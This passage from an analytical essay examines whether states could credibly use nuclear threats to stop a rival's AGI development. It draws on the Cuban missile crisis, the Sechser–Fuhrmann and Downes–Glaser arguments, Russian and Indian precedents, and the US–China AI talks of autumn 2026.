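Downes and Glaser think both leaders made concessions because both expected a conventional war to turn nuclear. News of the higher American alert reached Moscow too late to affect Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. He was reacting to the danger of an invasion, which the United States could easily carry out with conventional forces. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn’t Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue that Kennedy himself came to see nuclear superiority as useless.

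A threat over AGI would lack several things that helped Kennedy. The missiles were few and easy to photograph, and the Soviet Union could give them up and be no worse off than a few months earlier. The United States was also ahead and trying to stop a rival from catching up, whereas a lagging state would be trying to take away its rival's lead and would have no conventional option as convincing as an invasion of Cuba. Kennedy's concessions are still worth copying because they gave Khrushchev something to show for backing down. Keeping one of them secret made it easier for Kennedy to offer.

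### Whether a threat over AGI would be credible

Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear threats rarely compel. Nuclear weapons cannot seize territory or free hostages, using them would greatly harm the state that used them, and the state making the demand seldom has its survival at stake. The first and third reasons might not apply to AGI, because a nuclear strike could destroy data centers and a lagging state might believe that its survival depended on stopping its rival.

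If the lagging state considers it vital to stop AGI, it might be willing to run the greater risk of war. Suppose nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for each side, the lagging state values stopping AGI at 500, and the leading state values having it at 200. In the auction model, the lagging state would accept a risk of war of up to 33 percent and the leading state only 17 percent, so the leading state would give way. But the leading state may also consider AGI vital. If it valued AGI at 600, it would accept a risk of up to 38 percent, and the lagging state would give way.

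The harm a state would suffer by carrying out its threat is a much greater obstacle here than in most of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases. A Chinese nuclear attack on the United States would probably lead to China's destruction, and American leaders would know that China might survive quite well as the weaker power if it did nothing. China could instead threaten steps that only raised the risk of war, but it would have to keep raising that risk while American research continued.

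Downes and Glaser add that a nuclear threat is less believable when the state has another way to get what it wants. China could sabotage American data centers, which would be much less dangerous than starting a nuclear war, so American leaders might expect it to try that first. China would also have to abandon its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which would show it was serious but alarm countries it would want on its side.

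Even an American president who wanted to comply might find it hard to prove it to China. The data centers that companies use for AI research also serve paying customers. Switching them off would be easy for China to confirm but would do great economic damage. Stopping only the research would do less damage but would be hard to detect from outside.

### A Russian threat

Russia has less to lose from a worldwide halt to AGI development than the United States or China, because it has little chance of building AGI first. It also has the largest nuclear stockpile and no policy against using nuclear weapons first. Sam Winter-Levy told Luisa Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that when Russia cares enough about an issue, it can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear escalation or an accident.

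But Russia would have to stop both the American and Chinese programs. If it halted only the American one, China would take the lead, and Russia could hardly threaten China without losing its most important partner. Russia's repeated nuclear threats over Ukraine have also failed to stop Western military aid. Downes and Glaser note that American leaders did take the risk of Russian nuclear use more seriously once the invasion went badly, because so much was at stake for Putin. A threat over AGI would probably be more convincing if Russia's leaders had shown in other ways that they thought their survival was in danger.

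### Alerts and red lines

A lagging state could use its nuclear forces to express alarm without issuing an ultimatum. The simplest way would be to raise their alert level, but the rival might not understand the reason for the alert. In October 1969 Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make peace. He kept the alert limited so that the American public would not notice, which made it look like a bluff. He also failed to connect it clearly to his demand, so Soviet leaders had to guess what he wanted.

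India's attempt to coerce Pakistan in 2001–02 failed for another reason. India moved nuclear-capable missiles and 800,000 troops towards the border and kept the troops there for months without attacking. Pakistan made superficial concessions and soon went back on them. An AI company could make a similarly superficial concession by pausing its most visible project and continuing the research elsewhere.

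A more promising approach would be for the lagging state to declare that it would treat a rival's AI-enabled ability to disarm it as an attack. If the rival did not yet have that ability, this would be deterrence, and the rival could comply without giving up anything it had already built. The lagging state would not have to stop commercial AI, and its threat would be more believable because its ability to retaliate would be directly at risk. The red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, fully automated AI research, would come earlier and restrict much more.

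The threatening state would still have to specify which weapons it would not tolerate. It could name orbital interceptors above a certain number, or underwater drones that follow its submarines. But a communications satellite can have a hidden military use, and the state would be unable to see a rival's better method of analyzing existing satellite images. The rival could also approach the limit gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Russia threatened American missile-defense sites in Europe in 2012, but the sites still opened.

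A promise to respond to a violation by dispersing missiles and loading warheads would be more believable than a promise of war. These steps would also directly repair the deterrent, though in a crisis the rival might mistake them for preparation to attack.

### Bargaining and the talks of autumn 2026

A threat might also help a lagging state start negotiations, as it did for the Soviet Union in 1969. China could offer inspections of its own AI laboratories or limits on its missiles in return for American limits on interceptors and tracking satellites. American leaders might accept if they feared a crisis more than they valued those systems.

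Washington and Beijing already have a place to discuss this. They held their first AI dialogue in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). In statements after Xi's visit to Washington that month, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government accepted a limit on AGI. At the summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

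The incident channel could help if a data center failed and its owner suspected sabotage, or if one side raised its nuclear alert and needed to explain what it wanted. But a lagging state could also use the channel to deliver a threat.

In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If both keep to the understanding, neither could make a nuclear threat more credible by handing the launch decision to a machine. The understanding does not bind Russia or stop the United States and China from using AI to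 find each other's submarines and missile trucks.
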